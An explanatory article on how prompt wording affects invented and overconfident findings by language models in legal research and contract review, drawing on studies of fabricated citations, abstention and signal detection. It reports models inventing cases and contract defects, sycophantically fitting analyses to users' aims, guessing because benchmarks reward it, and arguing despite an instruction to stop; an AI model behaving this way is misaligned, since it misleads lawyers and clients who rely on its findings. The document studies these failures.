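# How prompt wording affects overconfident and invented findings in legal and policy analysis by language models

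## What the prompts ask for and how the errors are counted

Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are computer programs that generate text in reply to a written request. Lawyers, public officials and people without a lawyer use them to review contracts, find court decisions, check citations and compare policies. The models' analyses often contain mistakes. Some come from what the model has or has not learned about the law, and some may come from how the person worded the request. Asking for a list of the flaws in a document implies that it has some, and a model that follows the instruction too readily may invent them.

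### The tasks and the wording

Legal research means finding the statutes and court decisions that answer a question of law. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, earlier decisions guide or bind later courts, so lawyers have to cite cases for their arguments. A narrower task is to check whether a cited case supports the sentence it is cited for. The lawyer compares the sentence with the case's holding, which is the court's decision on the legal issue. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) treats this check as a closed question in which either one of the holdings offered fits the sentence or none does.

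Contract review means reading an agreement for terms that are unclear, unlawful, missing or bad for the client. Comparing statutes or policies means checking two texts for conflicts and gaps, as when a town's lawyer asks whether a local rule on keeping records contradicts a state law. An official deciding on a measure may also want a summary of the evidence, and a model writing one can cite a study that does not exist or present a tentative result as firm.

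Different legal tasks need different standards for identifying errors. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial legal research software by comparing its answers with the law as it stood. They note that the text in the prompt would be the more important standard for contract analysis and summaries.

A prompt is the text that a person gives the model, including the question, any documents and any instructions. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that a developer or a firm places ahead of the user's words, usually where the user cannot see it. The wording of either can change the answer. When Magesh and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison, they put a short instruction before each question telling the model to answer precisely, to cite case law and not to "hedge unless absolutely necessary". A lawyer who saw only the question and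 the reply would not know that this instruction may have made the reply sound more certain.

The effect of wording is easiest to see on a document that has nothing wrong with it. The following clause is a fictitious example, not an experimental result.

> Either party may end this agreement by giving the other 30 days' notice by email. The Client shall pay for all work done before the agreement ends.

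Suppose that the other clauses give the parties' email addresses and the rates of pay, and that the governing law allows both sentences. The clause then has no defect, and the correct answers are these:

| Request | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| "List the problems." | The clause has no problems. |
| "List any problems, or say there are none." | The clause has no problems. |
| "Help me get out of this contract." | Give notice by email, wait 30 days and pay for the work done by then. The clause offers no quicker or cheaper exit. |

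"List the problems" is a fault-finding request, wording that asks for problems, risks, conflicts or weaknesses and so presupposes that some exist. To answer correctly, the model has to reject that presupposition. The words "or say there are none" are a permission instruction because they allow the model to report no problems. Other permission instructions let it choose "none of these" or say that it does not know. Both prompts are about the same clause, so the answer should be the same. Any difference between the two replies comes from the wording or from chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

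"Help me get out of this contract" is a helpfulness instruction, which urges the model to be useful, complete or supportive of the user's aim. Here the aim is consistent with the contract, because the clause lets either side leave. The two conflict if the user wants to leave tomorrow without paying. A model that then declares the notice period unenforceable to please the user shows sycophancy, the tendency to fit an answer to the user's view or wishes even when that makes the answer less accurate. A user can also build a false premise into the question, for instance by asking why the clause is void.

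### Invented and overconfident findings

A finding is any claim a model makes in its analysis, such as that a clause has a defect or that a case supports a point. An invented finding has no basis in the text under review or in the law. An overconfident finding is stated with more certainty than its chance of being right warrants. Findings are often both, but they can be just one. If a model says that a clause "might conceivably" breach a consumer statute that does not exist, the finding is invented despite the cautious wording. If appeal courts disagree about whether a certain penalty clause is valid and the model says flatly that it is void, the finding is overconfident but not invented, because the clause's validity really is in doubt.

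Because a single answer rarely shows whether a model is overconfident, researchers collect many answers and compare the stated confidence with the share that are right. If a model states 90% certainty for each of a hundred findings and sixty are right, it is overconfident by thirty percentage points; a well-calibrated model would get about ninety right. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) reported that three models in the study *Large Legal Fictions*, now several generations old, all tended to be overconfident on legal questions. A hedged answer can also be wrong. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, LexisNexis's research tool described a point of employment law as unsettled in a federal appeals court that had recently settled it, and the researchers counted the answer as an error.

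A fake case has a name, a volume and a page number that anyone with a good legal database can look up. A checker can expose a fake weakness only by reading the clause, along with the definitions and other clauses that bear on it, and seeing that the weakness is not there. Real cases that a model misuses are harder to check than fake cases but easier than fake weaknesses. Magesh and colleagues consider misused cases potentially more dangerous than fabricated ones, because a checker has to open the case, read it, assess its authority and compare it with the claim.

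*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) partly measures the difference. The researchers assembled 1,300 short excerpts, most of them from appeal briefs that lawyers filed before 2022. They planted five kinds of errors in the briefs and had models with search tools look for them in a test set of 390. The table gives the share of errors that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, each found.

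| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Case name and citation do not match | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| Quotation has altered words | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |

The figures for page numbers partly reflect access, since free databases often lack the official pagination. The gap between missing and misused cases is harder to explain by access. Checking a supposed weakness in a contract is more like checking a misused case, because somebody has to read and understand the text.

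### Precision, recall and false findings

Suppose a reviewer gives a model the same 100 clauses twice, once with a fault-finding request and once with a permission instruction that allows the answers "no problem" and "cannot tell". Twenty clauses have one real problem each and eighty have none. The counts below are also illustrative.

| Wording | Clauses | Problem reported | No problem reported | Model declines to judge |
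|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-finding request | 20 with a problem | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Fault-finding request | 80 without | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Permission instruction | 20 with a problem | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Permission instruction | 80 without | 22 | 50 | 8 |

Precision is the share of the model's findings that are correct. The fault-finding request produced 58 findings, 18 of them correct (assuming the model named the right problem each time), so precision is 18/58, or 31%. Recall is the share of the real problems that the model found, here 18/20, or 90%. The false-finding rate is the share of items without a problem in which the model reports one, here 40/80, or 50%. Under the permission instruction, precision rises to 15/37 (41%) and the false-finding rate falls to 22/80 (27.5%), but recall drops to 15/20 (75%).

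An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer, argue or choose because the basis for doing so is missing or uncertain. The table has ten abstentions, all under the permission instruction. In contract review, "This clause has no problem" counts as a finding rather than an abstention, and it is the wrong finding for three of the faulty clauses.

By these counts, the permission instruction did not make the model better at telling sound clauses from faulty ones. Signal detection theory, which studies yes-or-no judgments, measures that ability as d′ ("d prime"), the position of recall on the normal curve minus the position of the false-finding rate. d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 for the fault-finding request and 0.67 − (−0.60) = 1.27 for the permission instruction. The instruction only made the model less ready to report a problem, which may still be what the user wants. A change in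 readiness without a change in d′ is called a threshold shift.

Precision depends on how common errors are in the documents as well as on the model. If fifty of the hundred clauses had a problem, the same 90% recall and 50% false-finding rate would yield 45 correct findings and 25 false ones, and precision would be 64% instead of 31%. A test set full of planted errors therefore overstates the precision of a model that will work mostly on sound documents. Liu and colleagues altered half of their brief excerpts and acknowledge that real documents have a different error rate. Even with half the excerpts altered, GPT-5 with search tools had a precision of only 40.8%, which means that about six in ten of the passages it flagged were not errors. Its recall was 84.4%. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 had lower recall (62.8%) but much higher precision (76.1%).

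Part of the same test measures almost nothing but false findings. It contained 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, did not return. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weaker models treated absence from the database as proof that a case did not exist. GPT-5 searched elsewhere more often and left 33 of the citations undecided, which is a useful form of abstention.

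The accuracy of a false-finding rate depends on correctly judging which items were clean. When the researchers reviewed GPT-5's apparent false alarms, they found more than ten real errors by the lawyers who had written the briefs, and corrected the answer key. An answer key for contract review is likely to be less certain than one for citations, because lawyers can disagree about whether a contract term is a defect, whereas a person can look up whether a citation is correct.

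Demir uses other names for similar measures in a multiple-choice test of 5,314 passages, each with several candidate holdings. In 1,670 of them no candidate is correct, and the wrong-pick rate, in effect a false-finding rate, is the share of these in which the model picks one anyway. The false-abstention rate is the share of the other 3,644 in which the model chooses "none". (Choosing "none" counts as abstaining in this test even where it is the right answer.) To weigh the errors against each other, Demir scores a system as k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of the true ratio and tries k = 1, 5 and 10. In contract review, a missed finding could be the worse error, since an overlooked liability clause may cost a client far more than the ten minutes a lawyer spends on a false alarm.

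### How common the errors are

Magesh and colleagues tested three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated the American market. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents from a legal database and passes them to a language model along with the question. Some of the marketing had promised citations free of "hallucinations", meaning false content that a model makes up. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions in advance, so that they could not select the ones the tools got wrong, and ran them between March and May 2024. They graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source.

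Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also a Thomson Reuters product, on 33%. One Westlaw answer relied on a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, and another stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held. Recall, which in question answering is the share of all questions answered correctly, was 65% for Lexis+ AI but only about 20% for Ask Practical Law AI, which gave incomplete replies to most of the other questions. When incomplete replies are excluded, about 79% of Lexis+ AI's answers were accurate, compared with about 54% for Ask Practical Law AI and 56% for Westlaw. A tool can therefore have a low hallucination rate because many of its replies are incomplete, even if nearly half of its complete answers are wrong.

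A longer answer has more claims that can be false. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, while those of Lexis+ AI averaged 219. An instruction to be thorough could therefore raise the share of answers with at least one error without making any single claim less reliable.

The tools did better on the 22 questions with a false legal premise than on the others, and Magesh and colleagues traced at most 6% of any tool's hallucinated answers to sycophancy. These results are reassuring, but the sample is small, and a refusal that mentioned the lack of sources counted as correct only on these questions. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions and do not present the hallucination rates of 17% to 33% as typical of everyday use. LexisNexis has since replaced the version of its tool that they tested.

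Liu and colleagues provide better evidence of change over time. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 (late 2025), and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% in the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These rates are shares of citations, so they can't be compared directly with the 17% to 33%, which are shares of questions. They are also a lower bound, because the researchers counted only citations that matched no real case or carried the wrong case name, and didn't count real cases that failed to support the argument. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which leaves more for a person to check.

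The researchers based their prompts on real court filings that contained fabricated citations. The examples they published ask the model to draft an objection for a litigant and cite supporting cases, and none of them permits the model to reply that it found no such case. In the other study, the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge. Neither team varied the wording, so their figures measure the problem under only one way of asking and cannot show how much a different request would have changed it.

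Readers may not notice the difference between sound advice and confident advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people in Britain, who read short answers to 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property. Each problem had one answer by ChatGPT-4o and one by a lawyer. Participants who did not know the source rated their confidence in acting on the advice, on a nine-point scale, at 7.23 for the model's answers and 6.74 for the lawyers'. A repeat with new participants found a smaller gap, 7.08 to 6.82. Among people who knew the source, the difference was not significant. When asked to guess who had written what, participants ranked the lawyer's text as the more lawyer-like of a pair about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

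Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was accurate, so the results do not show that people preferred wrong answers. The results also do not explain the preference. The model's texts were shorter and harder to read than the lawyers', and the researchers suggest readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge and that models often sound surer than they should.

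## Why a prompt can lead a model to invent a finding

The best-developed explanation for invented and overconfident answers concerns how developers score their models. Only part of it has been proved mathematically. Two other explanations, one about training on people's preferences and one about what a request implies, have less evidence behind them.

### The scoring argument

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model which fits those documents well will make errors even if the documents contain none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen too little about a person cannot tell the right birthday from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear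 there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof extends one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023).

Like a birthday, a case citation can't be inferred, because nothing in the facts of a dispute reveals the volume and page where the decision appears. But rarity can't fully explain fake citations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a peer-reviewed version of the argument in *Nature*, notes that published works tend to appear in many documents, yet models have often invented references. It suggests that a neural network may be a poor substitute for a database of titles.

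A model does not have to invent an answer when it lacks one. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never invents anything, because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They blame benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare models, for how rarely real models give that reply.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a court's holding with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues call the proof of this trivial. They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, language models grade replies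 on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, for failing to help the user, and a fair answer with invented facts could score 5 or 6.

The proof is about scores and doesn't establish whether they made the models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark results. This is plausible, but they don't test it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) come closer to a test by training copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on mathematics problems and varying only the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got 11.4% of the problems wrong. With a penalty of 10 points, it abstained on 34% and got 2.75% wrong. Scoring during training can therefore change how readily a small model guesses, but it is still a conjecture that this explains the behavior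 of the large commercial models.

In an experiment reported in the *Nature* paper, researchers gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions, once on their own and once with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
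| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. The instruction nearly eliminated the difference between the two models. It raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56 points. These were trivia questions, and few lawyers would forbid a model to abstain. Still, an instruction not to hedge, like the one Magesh and colleagues gave GPT-4, also encourages a model to answer rather than abstain.

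### Stating the threshold in the prompt

If guessing raises a model's score because wrong answers lose no points, the obvious remedy is to deduct points for them. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the user wants the model to have before it answers. A correct answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0.

The expected score of answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

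For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) If a model is 80% sure that a penalty clause is void, saying so has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If it is only 60% sure, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

Other researchers had already proposed penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt itself should state the scoring rule, beginning with words such as "Answer only if you are > t confident". A student who knows how wrong answers are marked can decide when to guess, and the hope is that a model can do the same. The *Nature* paper uses an equivalent rule that is easier to explain, in which an error earns nothing and an abstention earns t points.

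Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt had mixed results. In the *Nature* experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the same factual questions. With a penalty of one point per error, stating the rule in the prompt raised GPT-5's mean score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gained less. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero, which is worse than if it had never answered.

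Two other teams found that models barely responded to penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also varied the penalty up to 100, a level at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Their models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, still answered nearly everything. Telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

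The disagreement may come from the wording of the rule or from the questions, since models seem more likely to abstain on obscure facts than on exam problems. These experiments don't settle the cause, but other work shows that wording matters a lot. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked on other models failed on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, the model abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

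Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the effect of permission to abstain separately from the effect of a numerical threshold. The study used 12 versions of small open models and 500 factual questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to a prompt with a 75% threshold raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it. With a permission line but no threshold, the abstention rate was 55%.

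The models in Moon's test became too cautious. At a threshold of 50%, they answered only 7% of the questions. A filter outside the model, based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, would have let through 46%, and 71% of those answers were correct. For contract review, this suggests that a permission instruction can suppress good findings along with bad ones. Moon tested short factual questions on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect may differ for contract review or for larger models.

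Users can also apply the threshold themselves by discarding answers whose stated confidence falls below it. When Wang and colleagues did this, every model's score on their hardest test improved but stayed negative. The method works only if confidence figures mean roughly the same thing from one task to the next. When Moon adjusted the figures on one set of trivia questions and applied them to a harder set, the filter did worse at a 75% threshold than never answering. A law firm that set its threshold on employment contracts could have the same problem with shipping contracts.

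The *Nature* paper acknowledges that real users seldom state a threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess". Much legal advice is hedged. The formula also covers only one answer to one question, whereas a contract review can list any number of findings. The same logic can be extended to a review. If a grader awards a point for each real defect and ignores the false ones, adding a doubtful defect can never lower the score. This extension is an inference, because no one in these studies scored a contract review that way.

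### Training on people's preferences

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on human judgments. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its replies get high scores from the second model.

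The training method rewards replies that raters prefer. A rater who does not know whether a clause is void may prefer a reply that lists six problems to one that reports none, because the longer list seems to reflect more work. The rater may also prefer a reply that agrees with the user. If raters do this often enough, the model learns to produce answers that look thorough and to agree with users (sycophancy). Mohamadi and colleagues remark that this kind of training can treat abstention as unhelpful, although they don't measure how often raters mark it down. Automated graders can have a similar bias. The *Nature* paper cites evidence that language models used as judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct.

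Moon compared four families of open models before and after preference training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, meaning the average probability a model gave its chosen option minus the share it got right, rose in all four families, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. A simple rescaling of the probabilities removed most of the difference. The models could still rank their answers by reliability about as well as before, but the probabilities they gave were too high. Kalai and colleagues reprint an older chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

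Preference training also has benefits. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. In Moon's test, the later versions of all four families scored better under a stated threshold than the earlier ones, even though they were more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. A model that becomes more overconfident on one task therefore doesn't necessarily give more wrong answers on another.

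There is also little evidence about agreement with the user. A multiple-choice question contains no opinion to agree with, so Moon's figures cannot measure sycophancy. Magesh and colleagues found little sycophancy in legal research tools, but most of their questions did not state a view either. A request like "Help me get out of this contract" gives a model much more to agree with. It is reasonable to hypothesize that preference training makes a model invent a defect in reply to such a request. Testing this requires giving the model the same contract with and without the user's stated wish.

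### What a request for weaknesses implies

"List the weaknesses in clause 7" presupposes that clause 7 has weaknesses. Linguists test for a presupposition by negating the sentence and checking whether the implication remains. Here it does, because "Do not list the weaknesses in clause 7" still implies that there are some. A careful lawyer who finds none will say so, but that reply rejects an assumption in the request. "List any weaknesses in clause 7" implies much less strongly that there are some.

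Models may fail to say that there is nothing to find because developers train and test them on following instructions to the letter. IFEval, one of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, includes tasks such as writing a summary of at least 300 words with three highlighted sections and no commas. The grader checks whether the reply meets each requirement, with no specific provision for abstaining. The prompt "Give me five weaknesses in this contract" has a similar form. If the contract has only two weaknesses, a truthful list of two fails the requirement, while a list with three invented entries added passes. In theory, this kind of grading clearly rewards invention, but the claim that it causes invented findings in legal work is a conjecture.

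A request can also act as evidence about the document. People who ask for the weaknesses in a clause often have a reason to suspect some, so a model can reasonably treat the question as a hint. Suppose a phrase is four times as common in defective clauses as in sound ones. If 10% of clauses are defective, a clause with that phrase has a 31% chance of being defective. If the wording of the request leads the model to assume that half of clauses are defective, the chance rises to 80%, which gives the model reason to report a defect confidently. If that assumption is wrong, the model is overconfident and the defect it reports may not exist.

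Models respond to this kind of information when a prompt states it as a number. In an experiment in *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a text was written by AI after the prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. The higher figure made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, but their ability to tell the two kinds of text apart stayed roughly the same. In the other 24 comparisons, the models gave the same answer to nearly every text whichever figure they saw. Models that had only been pretrained gave the stated share too little weight. After post-training, five of the six model families gave it too much.

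The phrase "the weaknesses" contains no percentage, so it could have a weaker effect than in that experiment, or none. A contract reviewer could easily test this by giving a model the same sound clauses three times, first asking for "the weaknesses", then asking for "any weaknesses", and then stating that about one clause in ten has a weakness.

### Rare defects, and the test of a better prompt

Even a good reviewer produces many false findings when defects are rare. If 10 of 100 clauses are defective, a reviewer who catches 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 20% of the sound clauses reports 9 real defects and 18 false ones, so two-thirds of the findings are wrong.

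Suppose the user adds permission to report nothing, and the share of sound clauses that the model flags falls to 5%. The model may also catch fewer defects, and signal detection theory gives a way to work out how many fewer. The theory assumes that each clause gives the model some amount of evidence for a defect, more on average for defective clauses than for sound ones, and that the model flags a clause when the evidence passes a threshold. In the equal-variance version, the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of clause. The distance between the two curves is d′, and moving the threshold does not change it.

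Here d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. The position of 5% on the normal curve is −1.64. If d′ stays the same, the position for defects caught is 2.12 − 1.64 = 0.48, so the reviewer catches 68% of real defects. The reviewer now reports about 7 real defects and 4.5 false ones. The table compares this result with a true improvement, in which the reviewer still catches 90%.

| | Start | Threshold shift only | Better discrimination |
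|---|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 90% | 68% | 90% |
| Sound clauses flagged | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| True findings | 9 | 6.8 | 9 |
| False findings | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Precision | 33% | 60% | 67% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.93 |

Precision nearly doubles even though judgment does not improve. The threshold shift removes 13.5 false findings and 2.2 real ones, or about six false findings for each real one.

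An experiment can tell the two outcomes apart only if it runs both wordings on the same clauses, includes clauses known to be sound, and reports both recall and the false-finding rate. A fall in false findings alone does not show that the model has become better at judging clauses, and neither does a rise in recall after a fault-finding request. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which concerns the inspection of damaged buildings, notes that when a test contains many unsafe buildings, a model can gain accuracy by calling buildings unsafe more readily, without getting better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. Accuracy on contracts depends on the share of defective clauses in the same way. In the example above, the threshold shift raises overall accuracy from 81% to 92% when one clause in ten is defective, but would lower it from 85% to 82% if half were defective. A researcher using the same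 model and the same two prompts could therefore conclude that the permission instruction does harm if half the test clauses had planted defects, or that it helps if the test used ordinary contracts.

Researchers often report the position of the threshold as well. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formula, c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)), where H is recall, FA is the false-finding rate and z converts a percentage to its position on the normal curve. A higher c means a more cautious reviewer. In the example, c rises from −0.22 to 0.58. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies both measures to models that must refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. The prompts changed the models' readiness to refuse more than their ability to tell the requests apart. This result is a reason to check for a threshold shift in contract review, but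 the two tasks are too different to assume one.

Ten defective clauses are far too few for this calculation, because chance can easily account for catching seven instead of nine. If a model flags every clause, or none, d′ has no finite value. The calculation also assumes that the evidence varies equally among defective and sound clauses. If it varies one and a half times as much among the defective ones, which is plausible when some defects are glaring and others subtle, the same change of threshold leaves 77% of the defects caught instead of 68%, and d′ appears to rise from 2.12 to 2.39 although the reviewer judges no better. A safer method is to have the model rate each clause from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of a defect, and then plot recall against the false-finding rate at many cut-offs. The permission instruction has improved discrimination if it raises the whole curve, but has shifted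 the threshold if it only moves the model along it.

A prompt can also change the evidence itself, because a language model writes out its analysis before or while it reaches a conclusion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found something similar with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Changing the temperature, which the researchers had compared to a threshold, altered both the threshold and the discrimination (d′), because the model produced different answers to judge. A permission instruction might raise d′ if a model that no longer has to fill a list uses the reply to check the contract's definitions. It might lower d′ if the model takes "no problem" as a reason to stop reading early.

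## Experiments that let the model decline to answer a legal question

In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) asked small language models the same legal questions with and without a line allowing the reply "I don't know". With the line, most models answered fewer questions, and a larger share of their answers were right, but some models got worse.

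### The same questions with and without permission

The researchers drew 8,920 questions about court cases and legislation from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and from Wikipedia. Each question has a short answer, such as the judge who wrote a majority opinion or the country where a statute applies. They tested eight models, each with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which is small enough to run on a firm's own computer. One version of the prompt included the sentence "If you don't know the answer, respond with 'I don't know'", and the other left it out. The researchers ran each version once with five worked examples and once without any.

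The table converts some of the results into counts per 1,000 questions. SaulLM is a version of the French model Mistral-7B trained further on legal documents. Google made Gemma-2B, and Meta made Llama-2.

| Model | Worked examples | Permission | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM | Yes | No | 629 | 371 | 0 | 62.9% |
| SaulLM | Yes | Yes | 489 | 113 | 398 | 81.2% |
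| SaulLM | No | No | 609 | 390 | 1 | 60.9% |
| SaulLM | No | Yes | 99 | 45 | 856 | 68.3% |
| Llama-2 | No | No | 597 | 402 | 1 | 59.7% |
| Llama-2 | No | Yes | 550 | 405 | 45 | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2B | No | No | 368 | 630 | 2 | 36.8% |
| Gemma-2B | No | Yes | 293 | 667 | 40 | 30.6% |

When the prompt included worked examples, adding a line that let SaulLM decline to answer removed 258 of its 371 wrong answers and 140 of its 629 right ones. Assuming the line only made the model withhold answers and did not change the rest, 65% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with 37% of all its answers. The model was therefore selective, to some degree, in withholding its weaker answers. Without the examples, the same line made it withhold 86% of its answers. About 60% of those would have been right, nearly the same share as among all its answers, so withholding answers at random would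 have worked almost as well.

Without worked examples in the prompt, permission to decline did not raise precision in five of the eight models. Precision fell by 6.2 percentage points in Gemma-2B, 2.2 in Llama-2 and 0.9 in Gemma-7B, and by a negligible 0.1 in two others. Gemma-2B gave 75 fewer right answers per 1,000 questions but declined only 38 more, so the line giving permission must have turned at least 37 right answers into wrong ones.

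When the prompt included worked examples, permission to decline raised precision in seven of the eight models. Gemma-7B's precision doubled from 32.8% to 65.8%, and its recall rose from 29.9% to 45.8%. Withholding answers can't raise recall, so here too the permission changed the answers themselves or how the model phrased them. Phrasing mattered because the grading counted an answer as right if it contained the expected name. The researchers added rules to catch wrong answers that contained it, such as "the state of Louisiana, United States" when the correct answer was the United States. When grading required an exact match, permission raised SaulLM's precision only from 30.0% to 35.6%.

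Few models of that period abstained without being told they could. In El Hamdani and colleagues' test, abstention rates without the permission line ranged from zero to 9%. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), which tested GPT-4 and three other models on American federal cases, also found low rates on most tasks. The models almost never abstained when asked whether a named case was real, though many did when asked for a quotation and given no worked example.

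Naming the judge in a case is much simpler than analyzing a contract, and today's leading models are far larger. The experiment is still useful because it changed only the permission line, and it shows that the line can help or hurt the same model depending on the rest of the prompt. El Hamdani and colleagues argue that precision may matter more than recall in law, but they consider even 81% too low for high-stakes work.

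### Arguments without a common fact

A request for a legal argument may be harder to decline than a factual question, because a model can put almost any facts into the form of an argument. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to argue trade secret disputes, in which a company claims that someone misused its confidential information. They described each case as a list of factors, which are standard facts that favor one side. For instance, a non-disclosure agreement favors the plaintiff, and a product that others can take apart and copy favors the defendant.

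The prompt gave the factors of the current case and of two precedents, and asked for an argument in three steps. The plaintiff cites a precedent that shares factors with the current case. The defendant points out how that precedent differs and cites the other one. The plaintiff then replies.

In 30 of the 90 sets of cases, the current case shared no factor with either precedent, so neither side could draw an analogy. The first instruction in the prompt, which began with the word "IMPORTANT", required the model to say so then and "stop generating any argument". This is stronger than permission to abstain. The table shows how often each model followed this instruction.

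| Model | Times it stopped, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 |
| Qwen-QwQ-32B | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 |

Altogether, the models stopped in 66 of 240 trials. Each model's rate is only a rough estimate because it is based on 30 cases. Llama 4 Maverick stopped half the time, but its true rate could be from about one-third to two-thirds.

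Some of the baseless arguments would be hard to catch. In one, GPT-4o listed two factors that were in the current case and favored the plaintiff. But neither factor appeared in a precedent, so the claim that they supported an argument from precedent was invented. A reader who checked only whether the factors were in the file would miss the error.

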